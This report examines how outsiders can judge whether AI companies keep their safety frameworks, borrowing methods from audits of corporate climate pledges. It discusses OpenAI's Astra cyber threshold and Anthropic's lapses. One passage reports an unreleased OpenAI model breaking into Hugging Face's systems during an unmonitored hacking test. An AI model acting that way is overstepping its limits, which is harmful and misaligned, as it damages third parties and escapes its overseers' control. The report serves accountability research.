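# Measuring whether frontier AI developers follow their published safety frameworks

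## What safety frameworks promise and what following one means

A safety framework is a document that states which dangerous capabilities an AI company will test its most capable models for, and what the company will do if a model has them. These are capabilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, or speeding up AI research itself. Companies write these documents themselves, decide how strict to make them, and can change them later. They also hold most of the evidence about whether they follow them, so outsiders usually have to judge compliance indirectly.

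METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Four come up most often:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The first version came out in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
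- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which had reached version 3.0 by the end of 2025. Its thresholds go by the name of Critical Capability Levels.
- xAI's Risk Management Framework, which leans more on benchmark scores than most. xAI describes its contents as thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize".

METR found that all twelve safety frameworks include some limits on how the company deploys a risky model, but only nine define capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. xAI and Amazon are among the four companies whose frameworks give no such conditions.

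### One promise taken apart

A safety framework consists mainly of conditional promises that if a model has a certain capability, the company will take specified measures before going further. OpenAI's promise about cyberattacks is a good example because the company had to act on it in 2026.

A safety framework starts from a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the company must act. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human involvement. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The lower "High" level is for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations.

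Next, the developer tests the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested Astra, which it released that September as GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model builds attacks from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's staff worried that those vulnerabilities had appeared in the model's training data, so they assembled 20 more recent ones, and Astra did far better on these than its predecessor. In an assessment led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The threshold's definition includes no test score, so someone had to judge whether the results covered "many" systems and whether those systems were "hardened" enough.

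The promise also includes a safeguard, which is a measure the company promises to take when a model reaches a threshold, such as restricted access, monitoring or stronger security. For a High model, OpenAI promises security controls, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet worked out that standard when it published this promise in April 2025, so it would have to write one before resuming development.

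At OpenAI, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company that makes the promise therefore also runs the test and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

A promise's trigger is the event that requires the developer to act on it, and here it took sixteen months to arrive. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the work that did. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were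 sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. But some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August, so a strict reader could object that OpenAI paused only part of the work and did not halt further development. A more lenient reader could answer that "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", or that the stricter controls were the missing Critical standard. The wording supports either reading, even though OpenAI published an unusual amount about what it did.

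### The Seoul commitments

Most of these companies had also promised governments that they would write a framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", a company that could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds would not develop or deploy it.

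AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight numbered commitments in full, and three of them bear directly on whether anyone can check compliance. In the sixth, companies promise to adhere to the first five and to assign people and resources to the job. In the seventh, they promise to be publicly transparent about implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. In the eighth, the most interesting for an outsider, they promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework, and their adherence to it.

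The words "if at all" weaken the eighth commitment considerably, because a company can honour it by explaining that it involves no one from outside. The commitment still gives outsiders something concrete to look for in each framework, and a company that leaves the subject out has broken a public promise.

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and a framework is either on a website or not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed twelve frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The commitments carry no penalty, and six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

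### What the law adds

California was the first American state to make following a safety framework a legal duty. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

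California's statute lists ten topics that the framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The company decides where to set the thresholds and how good the safeguards must be. The statute in effect makes whatever the company writes legally binding, so a developer that makes exacting promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes loose ones.

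Several further duties help an outsider:

- A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- With each new frontier model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to fulfil the framework. It can put this in the system card, the report that developers publish with a model on its tests, risk ratings and safeguards.
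- It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years.
- It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

The last of these matters because a company that falsely announces "we followed our framework" now risks a lawsuit as well as embarrassment. Before 2026, it risked only embarrassment. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million per violation, and lists failure to comply with one's own framework among the violations. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the rule covers, and negligible for the largest developers. If the law changes behaviour,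 it will probably be because companies want to avoid the disclosures and bad publicity that a court case would bring.

The law's scope is also wider than that of some voluntary documents. California defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's "severe harm" begins at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. (OpenAI has since published a separate OpenAI (2026) document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for its legal duties.)

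New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Once it takes effect, large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendments also give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could in principle use that power to spell out what adherence means.

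Both state laws face federal opposition. An executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

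In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and its original timetable gave the European Commission power to fine developers of these models from August 2026. Signatories to the code commit to implementing the framework they write and regularly reviewing whether they have followed it. According to a provision that METR quotes, they must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they should always have at least one commitment in place for a model more dangerous than their current one.

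### Compliance, adequacy and outcome

Asking whether a company's safety framework is working combines three questions that can have different answers. Compliance is whether the company does what the framework commits it to do, regardless of whether the framework is any good. Adequacy is whether the framework would keep the risk acceptably low if the company followed it. The outcome is whether harm occurred. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) separates compliance from adequacy in the same way and treats reviewing each as a separate exercise.

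In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and reported that it had not fully complied. It had promised to test its models every three months, but finished its latest round three days late. Some of its tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic still lists these lapses and two others in its policy change log (Anthropic, 2026), and judges that all of them posed minimal risk. That judgment is easy to accept for the delay but harder to accept for the weak tests, because a model that underperforms on a test can appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. Anthropic thought a large error was unlikely.

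*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, called OpenAI's 2025 framework clearly better than the previous version but still "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment. One complaint was that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. If the criticism is right, OpenAI could keep every promise in the framework without much reducing the danger.

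In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the model's hacking ability. Nobody was monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

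It is less clear whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI does not call this a violation. The 2025 framework calls for protections against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model, and a test run may not count as deployment. If it does not, OpenAI complied and a third party was harmed anyway, which points to a gap in the framework. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the current document.

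The absence of severe harm is also weak evidence that a company followed its framework. The break-in fell far short of what OpenAI defines as severe harm, and so did everything else its models had done up to then. For most of that time, a company with no framework could have had the same record, because earlier models were not capable enough to cause such harm.

### Six verdicts on a promise

An outsider who takes a single promise and asks what became of it can arrive at one of six answers.

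| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The trigger occurred and the evidence shows that the company acted as promised | Anthropic promised a report on sabotage risks for each model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6 |
| Broken | The trigger occurred and the company did not act as promised | Mistral AI and Zhipu AI had published no framework ten months after the Seoul deadline |
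| Disputed | The main facts are public, but people can read the promise in different ways | OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra, set against "halt further development" |
| Not verifiable | The trigger occurred, but outsiders cannot see what the company did | OpenAI's promise to protect High models with security controls of a certain standard |
| Untested | The trigger has not occurred | OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model at the Critical level for biology, as of Astra's release |
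| Withdrawn | The company dropped or replaced the promise | Anthropic's original promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind |

Untested promises are the hardest to count. Suppose a framework contains twenty promises, of which four have come due and the company has kept three. Its record is three out of four. Counting the other sixteen as kept would raise that to 95%, and counting them as not kept would lower it to 15%. Many of the frameworks' most important promises concern models that do not exist yet, so this choice can affect the result more than anything else.

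It can be hard to tell whether a developer has broken a commitment or withdrawn it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April it added a clarification that it remained free to pause "even if not required by the RSP", which implies that the new policy does not require a pause in every case where one might be wise. Replacing the old commitment did not break it, but people who had relied on it lost what they were relying on, just as they would have after a breach. In another case, Anthropic missed its three-month testing interval by three days and responded by extending the interval to six months. Because it broke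 the original commitment before withdrawing it, an undated verdict on compliance would hide either the breach or the withdrawal.

It would be unfair to count a promise rated "not verifiable" as either kept or broken. Counting it as kept would reward secrecy, and counting it as broken would punish companies for keeping security arrangements confidential, which they often should. Homewood and colleagues point out that people inside a company, including board members, senior managers and staff on other teams, may also be unable to tell whether it follows its framework.

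### The problem of reputation

Even strong evidence that a company kept a promise may not show why it did. The company might follow its framework because it means to, or it might do the visible parts because customers, regulators and possible recruits are watching. The motive hardly matters for any one promise, since a test run for the sake of the company's image is still a test, but it affects what an outsider can infer about the other promises. A company that cares only about its reputation has little reason to do the parts outsiders can't see, which include much of the security work and most of the judgement calls about thresholds.

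So each piece of evidence has to face the same question: would we see the same thing if the company cared only about its reputation? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise. The odds that a company is sincere, after seeing the evidence, equal the odds before multiplied by

P(evidence | sincere) / P(evidence | cares only about reputation).

As an invented example, suppose a sincere company would publish a system card 95% of the time and a company that cares only about its image would do so 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a published system card should move someone who started at even odds from 50% to 51% confidence that the company is sincere. If the evidence were something that 60% of sincere companies would do and only 10% of the others, the ratio would be 6, and the same person should move to about 86%. A single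 awkward fact can therefore be much stronger evidence about sincerity than a large pile of published documents.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and real cases, such as Anthropic's admission that it ran some tests late, are ambiguous. Outsiders would probably never have discovered the delay, so a company concerned only with its image could have kept quiet. But admitting a three-day delay is also a low-risk way to look candid. Anthropic's admission that some tests had left out basic techniques is better evidence, because it gave critics a reason to doubt results the company had already relied on.

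## How researchers check whether companies keep climate pledges

Large companies were promising to cut their greenhouse gas emissions long before any AI developer had a safety framework, and more than a thousand of them had targets due in 2020. As with safety frameworks, a company can improve its reputation by announcing a climate target whether or not it intends to meet it. Researchers check climate pledges with follow-through audits, in which they take a fixed set of past promises and find out what happened to each. They also use trackers, which are public records of promises that an outside body keeps up to date.

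### What became of the 2020 targets

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) audited 1,041 firms with emissions targets ending in 2020. These firms directly emitted 2.5 billion tons of greenhouse gases that year, about 5% of the world's total. The study used 2020 because it was the first year when many targets expired, and waiting for the 2030 or 2050 targets would have made the findings too late to change much.

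The data came from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which surveys companies about climate every year. CDP asks each company whether it has an active emissions target and, if so, what the target covers, when it ends and what percentage of it the company has completed. Researchers can therefore follow a single target from year to year.

Jiang and colleagues included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of either the firm's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it buys. They excluded targets for the emissions of suppliers and customers, which firms control less and measure less consistently. The average target in the sample was a cut of about 24%.

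They then classified each target by what the firm said the last time it mentioned it:

| Outcome | Rule | Firms | Share of sample | Firms with news coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The firm's last report on the target gave it as achieved or 100% complete | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | The firm still reported on the target in 2021, and it was incomplete | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
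| Disappeared | The firm last reported on the target before 2021, and it was incomplete | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

The count of 320 is probably too low. The researchers classified a firm with several targets as "disappeared" only if it had neither achieved nor failed any of them, so a firm that met one target and quietly dropped another was recorded as a success. They also excluded firms that had stopped answering CDP altogether, reasoning that outside business events probably explained most of these exits. Some of those firms may have left to avoid reporting a missed target.

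The 633 successes are self-reported. Jiang and colleagues read the failed firms' sustainability reports to confirm that none had met its target, but they don't describe doing the same for firms that claimed success. They did compare the categories with firms' reported emissions cuts, and found that failed firms had cut less than those classified as having met their targets. That supports the classification as a whole, but it can't rule out false claims by individual firms.

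### Why vanished targets need their own category

Anyone who wants to know how often firms missed their targets has to decide what to do about the 320. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, point out that only 721 of the 1,041 firms gave an outcome at all. Of those 721, 88 failed, which is 12%. But if *m* is the share of the 320 vanished firms that missed their targets, the failure rate for the whole sample is

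(88 + 320*m*) / 1,041.

The failure rate is 8.5% if all the firms that stopped reporting met their targets, and 39% if they all missed. Leaving these firms out gives the 12% figure, which amounts to assuming that they met their targets as often as the firms that reported.

Firms that stopped mentioning their targets almost certainly did worse than those that reported a result. Many still reported their emissions to CDP, so Jiang and colleagues could work out what the result would have been. They checked only absolute targets, which limit total tonnage, because they lacked the figures needed to check targets set per unit of output or revenue. They found that 63.2% of the firms they checked would have missed. If the same share holds for all 320 firms that stopped mentioning their targets, about 202 missed and the overall failure rate is about 28%, more than twice the rate calculated without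 them. Nobody has checked whether the share holds for the other kind of target, so 28% is a rough estimate. The overall rate must lie between 8.5% and 39% if the firms' own reports are accurate.

Counting every vanished target as a failure would be unfair to some firms. More than a third of the vanished targets that Jiang and colleagues could check would have been met, and some firms had replaced theirs with a more ambitious target for a later year. Firms whose targets vanished had cut emissions about as much as firms that met theirs, but they had been more likely to fall behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020 itself.

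Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 came, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. The airline had set two new targets: to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. Someone who looked only at the new targets, which may well have been more ambitious, would not learn whether Finnair had kept its earlier promise.

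Counting disappeared targets separately also changes which industries look bad. About 39% of energy firms had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any industry. Only two energy firms failed, so a list of failures alone would make the sector look reliable. An opinion piece from the NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, combines the two outcomes in a single figure of some 400 companies that missed or abandoned their 2020 targets. The total is about right, but it hides that more than three times as many firms abandoned their targets as reported missing them.

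Fewer firms achieved their targets in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, mainly because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to publicly missing it, or that firms in other countries may make less reliable claims of success. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Either one is a reason to doubt that California's new law will make AI companies' records easier to interpret.

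### Who noticed, and what it cost

Firms were more likely to publicise success than failure. Twelve issued press releases on the outcome of their 2020 targets, and all twelve had met them. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets. Twenty-six of these firms acknowledged the shortfall, but only 16 used words such as "failed" or "missed". In the other ten reports, readers had to compare the target with the result to notice the shortfall.

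Journalists covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three firms had already acknowledged the miss in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the 320 disappearances.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether failed firms were penalized. They looked for unusual movements in share prices or trading volumes in the days around CDP's release of the data to investors, the publication of failed firms' sustainability reports, and news coverage of outcomes. To detect slower effects, they compared failed and achieved firms on how the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, the tone of media coverage, and rating agencies' environmental scores changed after the results came out. They found no significant penalty on any measure. With only 88 failed firms, the tests could have missed a small penalty, but a large and general one is unlikely. Further tests did not support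 the explanations that investors had reacted earlier, forgave firms for missing ambitious targets, or made allowances for the pandemic. The one exception was that failed firms with unambitious targets got lower environmental scores from the rating agency MSCI.

Firms did benefit from announcing their 2020 targets, though. The tone of their media coverage improved afterward, and so did their environmental scores from MSCI and Asset4, another rating agency. Share prices did not respond. The media covered 89 firms' announcements but only 51 firms' outcomes. Firms that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, which would make sense if they had noticed that setting a target earned praise and missing it brought no penalty. The researchers say this explanation is consistent with their data but do not claim to have proved it.

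The news covered only three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. The headlines about FedEx and Kraft Heinz mentioned the missed target. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's 4.2% worse, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. These two cases are weak evidence that the coverage hurt the shares, since share prices move for many reasons. But all three companies had been open about their failure, and Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish companies that admit missing a target more than those that hide it.

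The same could happen with AI developers. An outsider who counts only admitted lapses will rank a company that never reviewed its own compliance above Anthropic, which did such a review and admitted lapses.

Some evidence suggests that scrutiny helps. Firms whose emissions had received more media attention before 2020 met their targets more often and dropped them less often, and targets failed or disappeared less often in countries with a freer press. These are correlations, and heavily covered firms may differ in other ways.

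### Recording thousands of pledges

An audit like this comes too late to influence the promises it covers, so trackers are useful too. The broadest one for climate is Net Zero Tracker, run by four research groups, including the NewClimate Institute and the University of Oxford. It covers every country, large cities and regions, and about 2,000 of the largest listed companies.

Net Zero Tracker's *Methodology* describes how trained volunteers read a company's public documents and record what they find using a codebook, a set of written rules for turning text into entries. They record, for instance, whether the target covers emissions from suppliers and customers, whether the company reports on progress every year, and whether it plans to pay for cuts elsewhere in place of its own. A second person checks the entries. In an earlier version of the tracker, the two coders' results were identical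 in 94% of cases.

That figure shows that the rules are clear enough for two people to apply the same way, but both coders read the same company documents, so their agreement doesn't show that the documents are true. The consortium accepts this limit and says its job is to reflect public information without making value judgements. It also warns that a company with many "green lights" on the consortium's website does not necessarily have a good target.

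According to Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026*, 64% of the listed companies it follows have a net zero or similar target. Of the companies with targets, 78% have a plan for carrying them out, but only 11% meet all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria for integrity. Counting only pledges would give a much more favorable picture, as would counting only how many AI companies have published a framework.

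Until 2026, Net Zero Tracker mostly offered snapshots, which made it hard to spot a company weakening a pledge between one snapshot and the next. In July it released a historical dataset that follows the pledges of more than 4,000 governments and companies back to 2015 (Net Zero Tracker, 2026). More than 700 volunteers helped to build it from original documents. Green (2026) explains in *Beyond the Snapshot* that the dataset has an entry for every month, so researchers can see roughly when a target year or an interim goal changed. The first release contains only data on the targets themselves, but Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, which contributes to the project, describes a set of around 90 indicators that also covers governance and carbon credits.

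A difference between old and new versions of a document does not always mean that a company has weakened its pledge. In the early results, some apparent cases of backtracking turned out to be changes in how companies defined the target or measured emissions, or corrections to the tracker's historical records. But in November, Net Zero Tracker published its first study of changes at the world's 50 largest listed companies, and found that more of them were weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Some had kept the net zero target itself but loosened the interim milestones, narrowed the emissions it covered, or started calling the commitment an aspiration. The consortium plans to release a public tool for tracking such changes in early 2027.

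### Judging whether a pledge is credible

The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, from the NewClimate Institute and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, covers far fewer companies in much more depth. Its researchers study 20 to 25 multinationals for each edition and rate their transparency and integrity separately. Carbon Market Watch's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) defines transparency as how far a company publishes the information that outsiders need to understand the integrity of its approach, while integrity concerns the quality of the approach itself. A company can therefore get credit for clearly describing a weak plan, and the transparency rating still shows when a promising plan is vague.

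The researchers look at how a company tracks its emissions, how it sets targets, whether it is making the main changes its industry needs, and what it does about the emissions that remain. NewClimate Institute (2025) describes a revision of the method that added a separate assessment of each company's emissions over the previous five years. Before that, the method focused less on whether companies were making progress.

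In 2025 all 20 companies were rated moderate, poor or very poor for integrity, and none reached "reasonable", which Carbon Market Watch (2025) calls the midpoint grade. Apple, H&M and Stellantis were among the few rated moderate (NewClimate Institute, 2025). The 20 also included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also have AI safety frameworks.

A low integrity rating mostly means that a company's strategy falls short of what the researchers think is needed to limit global warming to 1.5°C. A company could meet every target it had set and still get a low rating. Companies can dispute the rating by disputing the researchers' standard, but it is harder to dispute the finding that a firm promised a 24% cut and made a 20% one.

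After four editions in which 16 authors assessed 55 companies, the team told NewClimate Institute (2026) that credibility usually depends on details: how a company defines its target, which emissions it leaves out, and whether its plans would change the business. Finding those details took days per company because they were scattered across sustainability reports, CDP answers, press releases and other documents that did not always agree. Frederic Hans, one of the three researchers who led the work, said that companies' freedom to choose how they present their data made it much harder to judge what was credible.

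Some companies dismissed the Monitor's findings in public while their sustainability staff discussed them constructively in private. A former sustainability chief at a European train operator told the team that he had used its advice on buying renewable electricity to persuade his own management, although the Monitor had never covered his company. These accounts come from the Monitor's own team and can't show how much it changed overall. No company has received a "high integrity" rating in any edition, and the Monitor partly blames industry standards that do not always reward deep changes.

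### Letting companies see their draft scores

Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to change, uses its Net Zero Company Benchmark to assess each company's progress. The October 2026 edition covers 161 companies. The benchmark divides broad topics, such as governance, into narrower ones, such as executive pay, and then into yes-or-no questions (Climate Action 100+, *Methodologies*, 2026). These questions are easier to apply consistently than an overall judgement of quality, but a company can satisfy many of them just by publishing a suitable statement.

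Several organisations share the work. A centre at the London School of Economics makes most of the assessments, using companies' own disclosures. InfluenceMap examines whether companies' lobbying, directly or through industry associations, fits the goals of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Carbon Tracker checks whether companies' accounts reflect climate risk and whether oil and gas companies' possible spending on new projects fits various climate scenarios. Checks on lobbying and spending are harder to pass with a well-written document than assessments based on disclosures.

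Companies can see their draft scores before publication. According to Climate Action 100+'s *Company Review and Redress Process* (2026), the London centre planned to give them from late May to 22 June 2026 to object to its assessments. The centre changes a score only if the company can point to public evidence, and where possible it explains why it has rejected an objection. The review catches errors, and the requirement for public evidence prevents companies from improving their scores through private assurances.

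However, the cut-off for new public evidence was also 22 June, so a company that saw a "no" in its draft could apparently publish a statement during the review and ask for a "yes". An investor who wants better disclosure might count that as a success, but anyone studying what the company does would learn only that it responds to being graded.

The benchmark began in 2021 but did not assess whether companies' emissions had fallen until 2024, when 65% of the companies had cut emissions, according to IGCC, an Australasian investor group. This figure does not show whether they had cut emissions as much as they promised. Climate Action 100+ (2026) released a framework in April that is meant to strengthen the assessment of absolute emissions.

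### What carries over to AI frameworks, and what does not

Several of these methods would work for AI companies with little change. An auditor can settle the list of promises before looking up the outcomes, so that inconvenient promises aren't left out. Two people can classify each promise independently. A tracker can keep every dated version of a framework, record the reason for each change, and score openness separately from quality.

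The way researchers account for missing outcomes in climate pledges also applies to AI safety commitments. Suppose twelve of a company's promises have come due. An auditor finds that the company kept six and broke one, but cannot verify the other five. Dropping those five gives a failure rate of one in seven, or 14%. The true rate among all twelve could be anywhere from 8% to 50%, and an honest auditor would publish that range.

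Letting companies review draft scores would also help. But some evidence about an AI company's security has to stay confidential, so if only public evidence counted, a company might be unable to correct a wrong score without helping attackers.

The main difficulty is that an emissions target has a unit, a baseline and a due date, and most framework promises have none of these. Suppose a firm emitted 1,000,000 tons in 2012 and promised to cut that by 24% by 2020. If it emitted 800,000 tons in 2020, it missed its target by 40,000 tons and made five-sixths of the promised cut. No similar calculation can show how far OpenAI's partial pause on Astra fulfilled a promise to "halt further development".

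Emissions figures are less reliable than the example suggests. A company can calculate the emissions from its electricity based on either the average for the local grid or the clean power it has contracted to buy, and the two methods can give very different totals. For reasons like this, NewClimate Institute considers emissions targets alone "no longer fit for purpose". But people who disagree about the accounting still measure emissions in the same unit, tons.

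AI promises have no common unit, even within a single framework. Anthropic's three-day delay in testing and a failure to pause a dangerous model would each count as one broken promise, though only the second could be catastrophic. The percentage of promises kept would therefore be a poor measure of safety. Comparing percentages between companies would be even less informative, because each company writes its own promises and a cautious one can make them easy to keep.

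Framework promises are also harder to check because most of the important ones have no fixed due date. Every target in the 2020 audit came due in the same year, so Jiang and colleagues did not need a category for untested promises. When a framework promise comes due usually depends on the company's own tests, as if a firm had to cut emissions only once it had judged them to be dangerous. The exceptions are promises with a schedule, such as Anthropic's testing interval or the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, which auditors can treat almost exactly like emissions targets.

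Companies rewrite both climate pledges and AI safety promises before they fall due, but AI companies do it faster. Jiang and colleagues studied only climate targets that ran for more than three years. By December 2026 only Anthropic's framework had existed for that long, and Anthropic had already withdrawn its original promise to pause. A dozen frameworks existed at the end of 2025, which is also far too few for the statistical analysis that Jiang and colleagues could do with 1,041 companies.

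Outsiders can spot changed commitments more easily with AI than with climate. A climate target can disappear when a firm leaves it out of the next questionnaire, whereas an AI company that changes its framework usually publishes the new version, and California now requires large developers to publish a justification as well. However, outsiders can lose the ability to check what would have happened under the old commitment. Jiang and colleagues could test abandoned climate targets because many firms kept reporting their emissions, but an AI company that drops a threshold may also stop publishing the test results that would show whether its models have crossed it.

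## Scoring how specific and testable the promises are

An auditor can only judge whether a company kept a promise if the promise is exact enough to break. Almost nothing a company does could break a promise to take the climate seriously, whereas it would break a promise to cut its emissions by 24% by 2020 if it cut them by less. Specificity is how exactly a promise states who does what, when, and what would show that it was done. Outsiders can measure specificity without the company's help because they only need the published text.

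### Counting vague commitments in climate reports

In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) measured how specific companies' climate commitments were. They used ClimateBERT, a language model trained on about two million paragraphs of news, research abstracts and company reports, to look for "cheap talk", meaning commitments too vague to hold a company to. They applied it to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, covering the roughly 1,500 large firms in the MSCI World share index.

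ClimateBERT first picks out the passages in which a company commits to climate action or describes such action. It then classifies each one as specific or vague. *Climate-Eval* (2025), a collection of tests for climate language models, quotes the team's definition of a specific passage: one with "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets". The cheap talk index for a report is

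vague commitments / all commitments.

A report with 40 commitments, 22 of them vague, would score 0.55. Bingler and colleagues wrote in an article for investors that commitments became nearly 20% more common between 2010 and 2020, while cheap talk rose by almost 80%.

Firms with more cheap talk tended to get more negative news coverage about the environment. In slides presenting the study, Bingler and colleagues reported no significant relationship between cheap talk and emissions over the whole period. Between 2017 and 2020, firms with more cheap talk increased their total emissions faster. For emissions from firms' own operations and the energy they buy, the result depended on how the team set up the analysis.

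The team also checked whether climate initiatives were associated with clearer promises. Among firms targeted by Climate Action 100+ investors, the share of vague promises was roughly four to six percentage points lower than among comparable firms. The share tended to be higher among firms that publicly supported the voluntary reporting recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, so signing up to a voluntary scheme was a poor guide to how specific a company's promises were.

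None of this measures compliance. A firm can increase its emissions faster than its rivals do without breaking any promise, and the index does not record whether a firm met its target.

Specific language also isn't a reliable sign that a company has low emissions. In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) applied the same classifiers to the reports of 828 US-listed firms. High emitters made somewhat more commitments and described more specific actions than other firms, although the researchers had expected the heaviest emitters to be the vaguest. Size probably explains much of this, since large firms emit more and can afford more people to write reports. About 69% of the smallest firms by market value had reports that counted as specific, compared with 95% of the largest. The two studies can both be right, since one looks at how fast emissions grew and the other at how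 high they were.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

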